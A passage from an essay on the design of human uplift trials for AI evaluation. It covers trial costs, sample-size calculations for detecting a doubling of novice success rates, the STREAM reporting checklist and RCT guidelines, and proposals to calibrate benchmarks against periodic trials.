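In METR's post, Righetti says the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations well. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. He expects studies of expert teams to be harder still, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure. Studies of novel dual-use work also need closer oversight.

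The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so a trial isn't necessarily more expensive than a benchmark. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model for very little, but Righetti points out that models now beat the experts on most benchmarks within months, which shortens the time a benchmark can help rule out risk. Having ten experts attend all 156 hours at an assumed $100 an hour would have added $156,000, or about 8%, to the cost of the trial, though finding ten who were free for eight weeks would probably have been harder than paying them.

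Models also change while a study is running. Active Site added two new models partway through its trial. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 late in their study, but only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results.

In a crossed design, keeping the same models throughout is better because it makes M − A easier to interpret, even though the models will be out of date when the results appear. The researchers can run newer models alone on the same tasks afterwards.

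### How many people it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose that a new trial has the Active Site control group's success rate of 6.6%, and that AI doubles it to 13.2%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[C(1-C) + A(1-A)]}{(A-C)^2}$$

with C and A written as fractions. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_{α/2} is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, z_β is 0.84. Then

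$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0616 + 0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 318$$

The trial would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in all, compared with 76 and 77 in Active Site's trial. An exact test, which suits rare outcomes better, would need about 350 per group.

Hong and colleagues didn't overlook this. They had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, also roughly a doubling, and planned for about 75 people per group to get 90% power. With those rates and a one-sided test, the formula gives 72. Their sample was too small because the novices did so much worse than expected. For a doubling, the formula simplifies to

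$$n = 7.85\left(\frac{3}{C} - 5\right)$$

and the required sample grows quickly as C falls. It is about 80 per group if C is 20%, 160 if C is 12% and 750 if C is 3%.

This complicates Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose a task that few or no controls can complete. On such a task, about 30 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 2% to 30%. But if AI only doubles a very low success rate, almost no affordable trial will detect the difference.

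Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate C realistically, but even a fairly large pilot leaves a lot of uncertainty. If three out of 40 novices succeed, the 95% interval for C runs from about 1.6% to 20%. Detecting a doubling of C could then require anywhere from fewer than 80 to more than 1,400 participants per group.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the 320 to about 540. It also says that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself. A crossed trial meant to show that AI helps novices more than experts could therefore need thousands of people if success stayed this rare.

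Crossed trials are more practical with graded scores. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per group at the 5% level, whatever the average score. The expert groups can be much smaller if they are used only to locate E, because the gap between experts and novices should be large.

### What reporting standards require of a baseline

Most existing reports leave out details that readers need to compare baselines. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers baselines in the fifth item of its checklist. For a human baseline, a developer must at least report:

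- how many people took part and what qualified them
- their scores
- how long they had and what resources they could use

Full credit also requires the developer to explain how participants were recruited and motivated, how long they actually spent on a typical question, and how uncertain their scores are. The developer must disclose important differences between the human and AI versions of the test, such as experts answering only questions in their own field. All of this must appear in the model report, even if someone else collected the baseline and published the details elsewhere.

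A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison, such as a stronger model's score or a threshold set by specialists. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models with ever more capable models can hide the fact that a model's absolute level of ability is worrying.

STREAM accepts that a human baseline may be uninformative once weaker models have far surpassed the experts. That is reasonable for the expert score (E), but it doesn't make the score of novices with only the internet (C) any less useful. A developer can meet every baseline criterion in STREAM without reporting C. The checklist was designed for benchmarks, and it would be more useful for judging uplift if it also included C.

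The 2026 principles contain 33 guidelines on the design, analysis and reporting of randomised trials. One requires researchers to specify and justify the control condition, which might be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. According to the glossary, people use "baseline" both for a control group and for the same participants' scores before they get AI. These aren't interchangeable, because people may improve with practice whether or not they have a model.

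*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses "treatment effect" rather than "uplift" as its main label, because "uplift" presupposes an improvement and researchers in different fields use it for different questions. A treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. The paper also proposes a template for claims that names the population, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. In that form, the laboratory trial's claim would be that giving novices access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core sequence by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9) over eight weeks, compared with internet access alone.

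That wording is clumsier than "no uplift" but much harder to misread. Someone filling in the template could not present a model's margin over experts as an effect on people, or omit that a trial compared two chatbots. The paper acknowledges that the guidelines are untested, and no pilot has yet checked whether following them improves studies.

### Regular trials, and an objection to significance tests

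Uplift trials take too long to run before every model release. In METR's post, Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. If a benchmark score rose by 20 points between two trials while novice uplift stayed the same, developers would know that another 20-point rise was weak evidence of greater uplift.

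At two trials a year, learning how closely the two measures correlate would take several years, particularly if each uplift estimate is as uncertain as Active Site's. The proposal also relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. Righetti limits it to models where they can do so, which excludes open-weight models such as Beam.

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose another way for large trials to inform benchmarks. They would use a trial to find exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then recreate those moments in text, images and sound as test questions for later models. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A test of only expert-written questions would probably miss that kind of mistake.

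They argue that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would instead record what people do at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes. They would also divide the task so that someone who fails one stage can still attempt the next, which gives researchers data on the later stages from everyone.

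They are right that a single yes-or-no result discards most of what can be learned from a trial, and their own ten participants were too few for a firm test. But variation between people is a reason to use random assignment and larger samples, not to give up on measuring the effect. An observer who sees a volunteer follow a chatbot's advice and succeed can't tell whether that volunteer would have succeeded with YouTube.

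Their rule of thumb for sample size has a similar problem. For an attacker with only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest testing at least 100 people with AI, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people. If one person did succeed, the researchers would still need a control group to judge whether AI made the difference.
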